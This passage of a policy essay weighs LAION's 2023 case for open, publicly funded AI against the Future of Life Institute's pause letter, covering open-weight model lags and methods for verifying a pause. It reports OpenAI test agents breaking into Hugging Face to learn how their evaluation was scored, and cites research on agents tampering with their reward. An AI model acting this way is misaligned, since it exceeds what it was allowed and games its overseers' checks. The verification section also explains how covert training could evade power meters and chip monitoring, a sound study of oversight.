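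LAION had changed its request within a month. Its new letter addressed only the EU, gave no number of accelerators and did not mention a pause. It was also more welcoming to regulation, which the petition had mentioned mainly in connection with its safety laboratories. The letter supports oversight only in general terms, although Hahn reported that it proposed a new oversight body.

The second demand put LAION in direct conflict with the Future of Life Institute. Schuhmann told Hahn that Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the Institute's president, had lobbied for strict rules. Tegmark had spoken at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022, a year before the pause letter. According to Hahn, Tegmark proposed separating general-purpose AI from narrower AI and classing the general-purpose kind as high-risk. This account comes largely from LAION, though Tegmark's slides from the hearing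 are public. Jitsev objected that the definition was too broad and covered many existing systems for image analysis and language modelling.

Parliament was already drafting the AI Act, while no government was preparing to impose the six-month pause, so in that respect the argument over the Act mattered more.

### Who supported the letter

LAION found stronger institutional support for this letter than for the petition. Its backers were 27 individuals and two organisations, ELLIS and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. The individuals included Schölkopf, Sepp Hochreiter of Linz, and Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The letter credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with inventing LSTM networks, an influential design for processing sequences such as text. Four of the nine supporters Hahn had named for the petition also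 backed this letter: Schmidhuber, Rish, Kersting and Rombach.

Several of the letter's listed supporters were already connected to LAION or to one another. Jitsev is listed as a supporter although he had helped write the petition. Sebastian Nagel worked for Common Crawl, the source of LAION's dataset. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens had co-written the 2018 proposal for a European hub modelled on CERN. Six of the 27, including Hoos, were professors at RWTH Aachen University.

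Hoos and Irgens's own network, CLAIRE, published a similar appeal two months later. In a statement of 26 June 2023, two days before LAION's petition closed, CLAIRE (2023) argued that AI was "too important to leave to industry alone" and called for a massive public effort to make the latest research and technology widely available. It was more specific about hardware in the summary of *AI made in Europe* (2023), arguing that Europe lacked the "massive, unified and AI-specific computational infrastructure" required for leadership in AI. CLAIRE noted that politicians in the United Kingdom and the United States were now discussing a CERN for AI, and thought it would be tragic if the EU missed its chance to lead.

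### The second letter, in September

On 21 September 2023, LAION announced another open letter to Parliament, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023). In April, LAION had wanted rules for foundation models to be proportionate. Now it went further and wanted lawmakers to regulate the applications of AI, "not the foundational technology". LeCun, who was among the supporters, had drawn a similar distinction between products and research.

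The second letter also asked the EU to reward open-source releases. A company could publish its base model and keep the rights to versions it had adapted for particular tasks. LAION's founders had described this kind of business to Hahn in the spring. Schuhmann said start-ups would give away their models, receive public support in return and earn money from services and adaptation. Jitsev would accept licences that let a firm build a closed variant, provided the base model stayed open.

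LAION also made the environmental argument that sharing trained models saves electricity, because fewer developers need to repeat the same training. In April, Schölkopf had made the same complaint about duplicated work. The argument is sound for developers who would otherwise train similar models from scratch, but many small firms could never have afforded to.

LAION's announcement doesn't mention a public supercomputer, the petition's main demand. That demand had been third of three in April, and by September it was missing from the summary. LAION may have been concentrating on a law that was close to completion.

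All nine members of the ELLIS board and the petition's four named authors backed the September letter. Schmidhuber, Rish and Kersting signed again, as did Ha, who by then ran his own company, Sakana AI. None of the six Aachen professors signed this one.

### Mozilla's statement

In October 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It drew a much broader group, though its 1,821 signatories were about half as many as LAION's petition had attracted. They included Ng, LeCun, Rish and Jitsev, as well as Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, two people from Hugging Face, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and researchers known for studying discrimination by AI systems, such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji.

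The statement acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models and that poorly prepared developers can deploy them badly, but says the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It therefore sets three aims: independent research into the risks, better tools for regulators to monitor large systems, and lower barriers for new developers.

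Mozilla got so many people to sign its statement by leaving the hardest question open. The signers say they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and they support a range of approaches "from open source to open science". The statement could therefore be signed both by people who wanted every model's weights on the internet and by people who only wanted companies to publish their methods. It shows wide support for openness as a principle, but it is poor evidence of support for LAION's demand that developers release weights, data and code together. Published seven months after the pause letter, it contains no request for a supercomputer and no discussion of a pause.

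A later petition, Mozilla Foundation's *Add Your Name*, is more specific and calls for open-source collaboration "with safeguards to prevent misuse", fair access to AI resources, publicly provided tools and enforceable rules. It rejects self-regulation by companies.

### People who signed on both sides

Hahn named nine supporters of the petition. None of them appears in the list of prominent pause letter signers that the Future of Life Institute printed in May 2023, or in Career Settler's copy of the early names. Those two lists cover less than 5% of the letter's signatures, so any of the nine could still have signed.

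Some people who signed the pause letter also backed the later replies. Three of the 27 people behind LAION's April letter had signed the pause letter: Hoos, Hector Geffner and Gerhard Lakemeyer, who all taught at Aachen. Bart Selman and Alan Mackworth signed the pause letter and the AAAI letter. Krishna Gade, who runs Fiddler AI, signed the pause letter and Mozilla's statement. The evidence is good for Hoos, Geffner and Selman, but for Lakemeyer, Mackworth and Gade it rests on Career Settler's copy.

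In the Humboldt Foundation interview *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos said he wanted to use the six-month pause to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation they needed. He also wanted Europe to spend more on AI, and he saw a pause for the largest models and public investment in research as parts of the same policy.

All six of these people signed replies that do not address the pause. No prominent person is known to have backed both the pause letter and LAION's petition, which calls slowing down a mistake. The conflict between the two camps therefore came mainly from that passage of the petition, which LAION left out of the letter it wrote a month later.

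### A discussion at Charles University

JanPro, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, described a discussion at Charles University in Prague where people compared the pause letter directly with LAION's petition. About 20 people took part, two of them assistant professors and the rest students of AI and machine learning. One of the professors had sent round both texts and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the bias and environmental impact of large language models.

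At the start, 16 people favoured LAION's petition and two, including JanPro, favoured the pause letter. The students thought open-source development was obviously good. After an hour of argument, more than half considered the risk of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe to be serious, and no longer thought the problems in the 2021 paper were equally important. Nobody changed their mind about LAION, but one student who had been in JanPro's discussion group came to support the pause letter.

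This account comes from one participant, JanPro, who was not neutral. JanPro considered the petition accelerationist (in favour of faster AI development) and complained that a professor had presented the Institute as suspicious and LAION as the academics' choice. The claim that academics preferred LAION was doubtful, given how many professors had signed the pause letter.

The result is still interesting because it goes against what JanPro might have wanted to report. The students accepted much of the Institute's diagnosis but kept LAION's remedy, though one might expect people who come to fear a catastrophe to move towards a pause. They may have believed LAION's claim that open research would make AI safer, or they may have liked open source for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. An hour is also a short time to give up a position they had just defended in front of a professor.

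### The replies compared

Only LAION's petition and the discussion between Ng and LeCun reject a pause outright. The other replies do not address it, and they differ most on what "open" should require of a developer.

| Reply | No pause | Public compute | Open models | Regulation of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION petition, Schuhmann and colleagues, March 2023 | Yes | Yes, at least 100,000 accelerators | Yes, with access to the training data | Not a demand; public rules for its safety laboratories |
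| AAAI presidents | Not mentioned | Resources for research on large models | No, but university access to company models | Yes |
| Ng and LeCun, April 2023 | Yes | Ng: public funding for basic research | Ng: more transparency | Yes, through rules for products |
| LAION, letter of April 2023 | Not mentioned | Yes, in the EU | Yes, with exemptions where appropriate | Yes, in proportion to risk |
| LAION, letter of September 2023 | Not mentioned | Not in LAION's summary | Yes, with incentives for release | Yes, in place of rules for the underlying models |
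| Mozilla, October 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Openness in general, to varying degrees | Tools for regulators; a warning against rushed rules |

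## Is the main danger the machine or the firms that own it?

People on both sides feared a "loss of control", but meant two different things. Humans could lose control of an AI system that acts against their wishes, or the public could lose control to the handful of companies that own such systems. A reliable off-switch would stop a rogue system but do nothing about a monopoly, because the company would control the switch.

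The Future of Life Institute raised both dangers in its pause letter. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But the six-month pause would have limited only the machines, and OpenAI would still have owned GPT-4 afterward.

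LAION worried mostly about the firms that own AI. Schuhmann told Smith that he was less concerned about an AI "breaking out" than about disruption at work and the inequality that would follow if big companies dominated powerful AI. He still saw some danger in the machines, and expected that within a decade AI might be able to "puppeteer" humanoid robots. But he compared a model with a magic wand, which most people would use well, and he thought that holding back powerful AI had drawbacks too.

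His example was an AI that could cure cancer within five years but carried a 0.001% chance of disaster. If the disaster killed all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be

0.00001 × 8 billion = 80,000,

while cancer kills about 10 million people every year. On those numbers it would be hard to justify holding the system back. With a 10% chance of disaster, the expected toll is 800 million and the answer reverses. The example therefore persuades only people who already think the machine is very unlikely to be dangerous. Schuhmann added that a democratic process should weigh such risks, and on that point he agreed with the Institute.

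### Grunwald's objection

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, went further than Schuhmann. In Hahn's article he called the fear of losing control to algorithms pointless, because programs have neither intentions nor an instinct for power. He added, "Their makers, however, have these in abundance." He thought the real danger was that a few managers and billionaires were shaping everyone's future without public debate or legitimacy.

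Grunwald was a member of the German Ethics Council, which published a long statement on humans and machines two days before the date on the pause letter. In Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023), he said that the Council regards humans as "consciously acting beings with intentions and freedom". His objection to the pause letter draws on the same distinction between humans and machines.

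He was probably right that programs don't crave power, but the Institute's worry doesn't depend on that. The pause letter cites a 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which argues that an agent trained to earn a high score may find that interfering with the scoring works better than doing the task.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in didn't require anyone at OpenAI to want it, or the agents to have an instinct for power. Grunwald's point about the makers still holds, but the break-in contradicts his reason for dismissing the danger from the machine.

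### LAION's argument in steps

Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that schools, government agencies and "entire nations" were becoming dependent on a few corporations, and that society should not have to rely on those corporations' benevolence. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few firms will control AI systems that everyone depends on.
2. These firms answer to no public.
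3. A public, open alternative would break the dependence.
4. Therefore, such an alternative would make society safer.

The first premise was a forecast in 2023, when Schuhmann told Hahn that billions of people would suddenly start using GPT-4 and ChatGPT once Microsoft built them into its Office programs.

The concern that a few firms would dominate AI has turned out about half right. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places on a leading capability index on 1 September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. Closed-model companies also have large revenues. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. But only 21% of developers in Mozilla's survey used closed models alone, while 29% used only open ones and 50% used both.

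The second premise is too strong. Hahn noted in April 2023 that authorities in the United States, Canada and Italy were already investigating OpenAI. California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026. But such courts and regulators mostly act after the harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House has a framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but that companies take part voluntarily. LAION's wording, "little transparency or public accountability", was milder than the premise and easier to defend.

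### How far behind open-weight models are

The third premise depends on how good the public alternative is. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argued for AI that governments fund and govern, but warned that it had to be competitive with private options "or risk irrelevance".

Nobody built LAION's facility, but the many open-weight models that companies released after 2023 provide a good indirect test. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in December 2024, scores 133. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth of the computation used to train GPT-4. The open equivalent of GPT-4 that LAION wanted therefore existed within 21 months.

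By then the leading companies had advanced further, so the more useful measure is how many months the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations.

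The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, scored 153.5, but the margins of error overlap enough that the two could count as level. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months under this generous test, and by six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

Other groups got similar results with different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figure.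 Epoch AI lists its other measurements in *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
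| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

A single snapshot such as Raschka's depends on the date it was taken. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind. The lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model.

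These numbers probably understate the true gap somewhat. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed companies also hold back some of their best models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the analyst Nathan Lambert finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

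Mozilla's figure shows what a lag of this size means in practice. It uses METR's measure of AI ability, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Mozilla concluded that either kind of model would do for tasks under eight hours, and that closed models had an advantage between eight and twelve. For most customers that is a small difference, and it gives them a real choice of supplier.

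### Who makes the open models

LAION expected public laboratories to provide the alternative, but companies did. The most successful are in China, which LAION's petition did not address. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen models alone accounted for 942 million.

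Download counts are a rough measure because automated programs fetch the same small models repeatedly. But Lambert and Brand found the same trend in adapted models, which other developers build from a released model. China's share of new adapted models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58% to 4% in about two years, so Europe, where LAION is based, now matters much less in this field than it did when the petition opened.

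Quality followed the same pattern. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders in December 2026, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Public institutions have also trained models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, but none leads any of these rankings.

Hugging Face (2026) is more encouraging about the volunteer community LAION came from. Individuals and loosely organised groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on its platform, though that includes models of every kind, even small specialised ones.

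Few of the big releases would satisfy LAION. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, let alone the data itself.

### Did cheap open models reduce the dependence?

They did for many everyday uses. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Hugging Face survey, gives an example from web design. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in one test, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens instead of $50. The saving per finished job can be smaller. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks that both models always solved.

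Customers have responded to the prices. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many different models, and Mozilla reports that eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Seven of the eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's rankings exaggerate the shift because they leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because they lacked good tools. Since so many developers use both kinds, open models have mostly given American firms' customers a second option and some bargaining power.

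Dependence on Chinese companies is different because they release their models' weights. Customers keep the model they downloaded whatever its provider does later, as AISI notes, and other firms can run it too. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it presented Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines.

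A company that publishes its weights this year may keep them private next year, and a downloaded model falls further behind newer ones every month. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way. Lambert expected the Chinese open-weight laboratories to be the first to run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026.

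The third premise therefore holds up fairly well for open models and remains untested for public ones. LAION's best remaining argument for a public laboratory is that one with a legal duty to publish would keep releasing models when companies no longer found it profitable, as long as governments kept funding the laboratory.

### Another builder in the race

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for someone who fears the machine itself. LAION's facility would have added another developer of frontier models, and developers with close rivals have less time to test a system before releasing it. The Institute blamed an "out-of-control race" for the lack of planning. Six months after the letter, Tegmark said that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by the competition. And if nobody knows how to control a system, it is just as dangerous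 when a government runs it as when a company does.

AISI says the size of closed models' lead matters because it gives defenders time to prepare for a kind of cyberattack while only closed models can carry it out, before anyone can download that ability without safeguards. A public laboratory that caught up with the leaders and published everything would remove that time.

Open models can sometimes help against a system that has escaped its builder's control. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. This supports LAION's case for open models, although GLM-5.2 was itself built by a company.

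LAION's supporters can reply that public laboratories have no profit motive to rush. The petition blamed "short-term profit interests" for the companies' behaviour, and a public laboratory could delay a model for six months without losing customers. But this reply is sound only if profit is the main reason for rushing and governments have no reasons of their own to rush.

LAION's own statements make it doubtful that a public facility would be willing to slow down. LAION wanted an open GPT-4 "as quickly as possible", in Hahn's words, before the companies' lead became unassailable. Its follow-up of April 2023, *Open Letter to EU Parliament*, appealed to Europe's "strategic independence". Pataki and Reddel later put the case more strongly, warning in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that this might be the EU's "last chance to catch up". The petition contains no rule for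 when the facility should slow down, and ministers who had spent billions on catching up would not be patient with a director who wanted to stop.

Vincent and colleagues offer a better safety argument for building AI in a public laboratory. Officials who have helped build a large model learn things about it that they can't learn by writing rules from outside, so they can regulate companies more competently. The argument holds even if the laboratory lags far behind the companies.

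A pause might also have helped LAION's cause by giving open developers time to catch up with GPT-4. Six months would probably not have been enough in 2023, since Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model Mistral released in April 2024, still scored 121 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-4's 126. At the lags measured in 2026, a six-month pause would let the best open-weight models roughly catch up with the leading models.

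## Would a pause have driven AI work out of sight?

LAION expected a pause to harm open research rather than give it time to catch up. In its petition, it predicted that corporate or state actors would advance "in the dark" while public researchers could no longer check how safe the most advanced systems were. In the version on openPetition, it also warned of AI development moving into "underground areas".

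The secrecy argument against a pause works only if four things are true: some developers would have ignored or evaded the pause, nobody would have noticed, public research would have been the part that stopped, and the world would have been less safe as a result than without a pause. Even without a pause, OpenAI was already keeping the details of GPT-4 secret.

### Who would have broken a pause

Schuhmann told Smith that legislating a slowdown was "a lost battle". He thought such a law would be hard to enforce, and that companies like OpenAI would continue their research whatever politicians decided, even if they couldn't release the result as a "new model".

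The companies' incentives support him. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does best if it continues while the others stop, and worst if it stops alone. A company that can't check on its rivals therefore has a reason to continue, whatever its rivals promise.

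In its published answers, the Future of Life Institute said it believed the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It pointed to the Asilomar biologists, who had halted some experiments before they agreed on rules. AI companies had far more money at stake, so a voluntary pause would probably have needed outside checks to last six months. The Institute meant to provide those checks by demanding a "verifiable" pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback.

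Much of what Schuhmann predicted would not have broken the pause, since the Future of Life Institute wanted to stop only training runs beyond GPT-4. A company could have spent the six months collecting better data and testing new methods on smaller models, then started a larger run the day the pause ended. This is the strongest version of LAION's argument because it doesn't assume that anyone would break the pause or hide hardware.

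### Hiding a training run in 2023

LAION's own claim that a GPT-4-scale run needed one tightly linked machine makes secret projects by unknown actors less likely. If the estimated 25,000 GPUs that Hahn reported for GPT-4 used as much power each as the 4,480 in LEAM's 4-megawatt design, the run needed about

25,000 / 4,480 × 4 ≈ 22 megawatts.

Few organisations could buy that many chips and power them in one place. An "obscure" one would have struggled to do it unnoticed, though a government might have managed.

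It is much harder to tell what a known data centre is computing. The same GPUs can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the building looks the same from outside either way. A well-known company could therefore have broken the pause in such a building, and outsiders might have learned of it only from an employee.

The pause letter called for tracking large pools of computing power, but governments had no system for doing so in March 2023. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the United States later required developers to report the largest training runs, but only temporarily.

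### Checking a training run in 2026

Researchers have since worked out in some detail how to verify a pause. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods for confirming that the declared work on AI chips is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
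|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computation and compare it with the declared amount | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
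| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their usual means | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that states could start using whistleblowers and interviews with relatively little preparation, but that operators could probably evade the technical methods until research advances. Governments could therefore have had some verification in 2023, but it would have depended on people disclosing what they knew.

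Research on detecting AI training with power meters has made some progress. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for that rhythm in simulated readings from a meter outside the operator's control. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with false alarms 1% of the time. Against the best disguise they tried, it detected at least 87% of runs within a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model.

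That is a serious disadvantage for a company that cheats in a close race. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many GPUs, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off a false alarm. Meters also help only at sites the inspectors know about. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats as an open question how well such sensors can limit hidden computation by an operator determined to deceive.

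Another approach is to make the chips unable to take part in a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing them into small groups whose outside connections are too slow to share training updates. This relies on the bottleneck Jitsev described, which has since eased.

### Spreading a run over many places

With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, instead of combining them after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says this cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of 500 and reduces performance only slightly.

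*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer version of DiLoCo from Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. On standard tests, the model matched one trained in a single data centre, and its training used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training. The model is small by modern standards, so the result doesn't prove that a frontier run would go as well. But Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that companies could link distant sites for frontier runs too.

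A company that splits a training run across several sites is not well hidden, because each site is still a large data centre and dedicated fibre connects them. Splitting the run among several cloud providers could be harder to spot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to breaking up a bank transfer so that each part stays below the reporting limit. The paper treats it as a serious possibility that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

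*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from training by many independent participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained the second way, over the internet. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the leading companies' models. Their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. They would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips this decade.

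The pause letter drew its line at GPT-4, though, which is now far below the frontier. Epoch AI puts models of GPT-4's generation at around 2 × 10^25 operations, and the largest active network it found performed about 9 × 10^17 per second. A run of that size would take

2 × 10^25 / (9 × 10^17) ≈ 22 million seconds,

or between eight and nine months, and somewhat longer to reach the same quality, because these methods waste some of the computation. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was large enough at its peak to do it in about 100 days.

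A limit fixed at GPT-4's level would thus be much harder to enforce in 2026 than in 2023. That supports Schuhmann's claim that a slowdown is hard to enforce. It gives less support to LAION's prediction of secret work, because a network that recruits strangers over the internet is hard to hide, even if nobody can easily shut it down.

### What public research stood to lose

A six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped almost no public research, because no public group had the computing power to train one in that time. LAION's volunteers could still have released OpenAssistant as they did.

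LAION had more reason to worry about a longer halt. The pause letter gave no end date for the government moratorium it proposed as a fallback. If governments had kept a moratorium until developers could show their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", it might still have been in force when a public machine with 100,000 accelerators was ready to train its first large model.

Some also worried that others would catch up during a pause. The Institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system they can't control. It was probably right about the timing in 2023, given how long open-weight models took to reach GPT-4's level.

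The same answer would be weaker now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies stopped for six months, they could lose half or all of that lead. A pause would need Chinese companies to join and their government to accept inspections.

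LAION was also concerned that outsiders would lose their ability to examine advanced systems. Outside researchers mostly study what companies release, so their knowledge would have become outdated if the companies had kept working but released nothing. On the other hand, they would have had six months to study GPT-4 without a more powerful model replacing it, which might have been the better option for a university group with little money.

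### Secrecy without a pause

No general pause followed the letter, so LAION's prediction was never tested. The leading laboratories kept competing and now have stronger models than the ones they have released.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how useful such a model can be to its owner. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with the model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, but a company that can speed up its own research this way still benefits from a new model long before selling it. Competition alone can therefore lead to the secrecy LAION expected from a pause, so it is doubtful that a pause would have left outsiders worse off.

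Caution can also lead to secrecy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists pausing model launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety measures. Schuhmann had predicted something close to this in 2023, when he said research could continue inside a company while the public saw no new model. But the Institute asked for a pause in training, which is almost the reverse of a pause in launches. Anthropic also gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, so the work is not completely hidden from outsiders.

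### Anthropic's six-week delay

The closest thing to a test came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of a training run, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that the start moved from November to January, mainly to give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said no security incident had prompted the decision.

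This was much less than the pause letter demanded. One company delayed one stage of its work for about a quarter of the time the letter asked for, and the public heard about it only on the last day of the month in which the run was due to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause, but neither could point to an outside check.

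The delay may also have had little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This larger effect supports Schuhmann's point that stopping a visible activity achieves little if research continues out of sight. But the estimate doesn't apply directly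 to 2023, when AI systems did far less of the research.

Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

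Anthropic said in 2026 that a pause would need participation from the leading laboratories and a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company's reason, according to a summary from Fudan University, is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving much for safety. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down.

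OpenAI has also paused. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 forced the company to stop its own model training for a time, Axios reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Much of what that would require is still missing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a 2026 open letter that asks governments to help develop the necessary "technical and governance tools".

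In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit that would cover research even if it never leads to a release. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Regulators could then cap the share used for research that makes models more capable. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this and 19% for serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

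## Does open scrutiny make AI safer?

LAION borrowed its main safety argument from open-source software. When a program's code is public, a stranger can find a flaw that its developers missed, the developers release a corrected version, and users install it. Schuhmann and colleagues expected academics and enthusiasts to do the same for open AI models, dealing with risks "more rapidly and transparently". A month later, in its letter to the European Parliament, LAION called this "safety through transparency" and added that researchers could develop ways to interpret how a model works and prepare countermeasures.

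This scrutiny argument consists of four claims: that more people will examine a model if its weights and data are public, that they will find faults its maker missed, that repairs will reach every copy, and that defenders will gain more from openness than attackers will.

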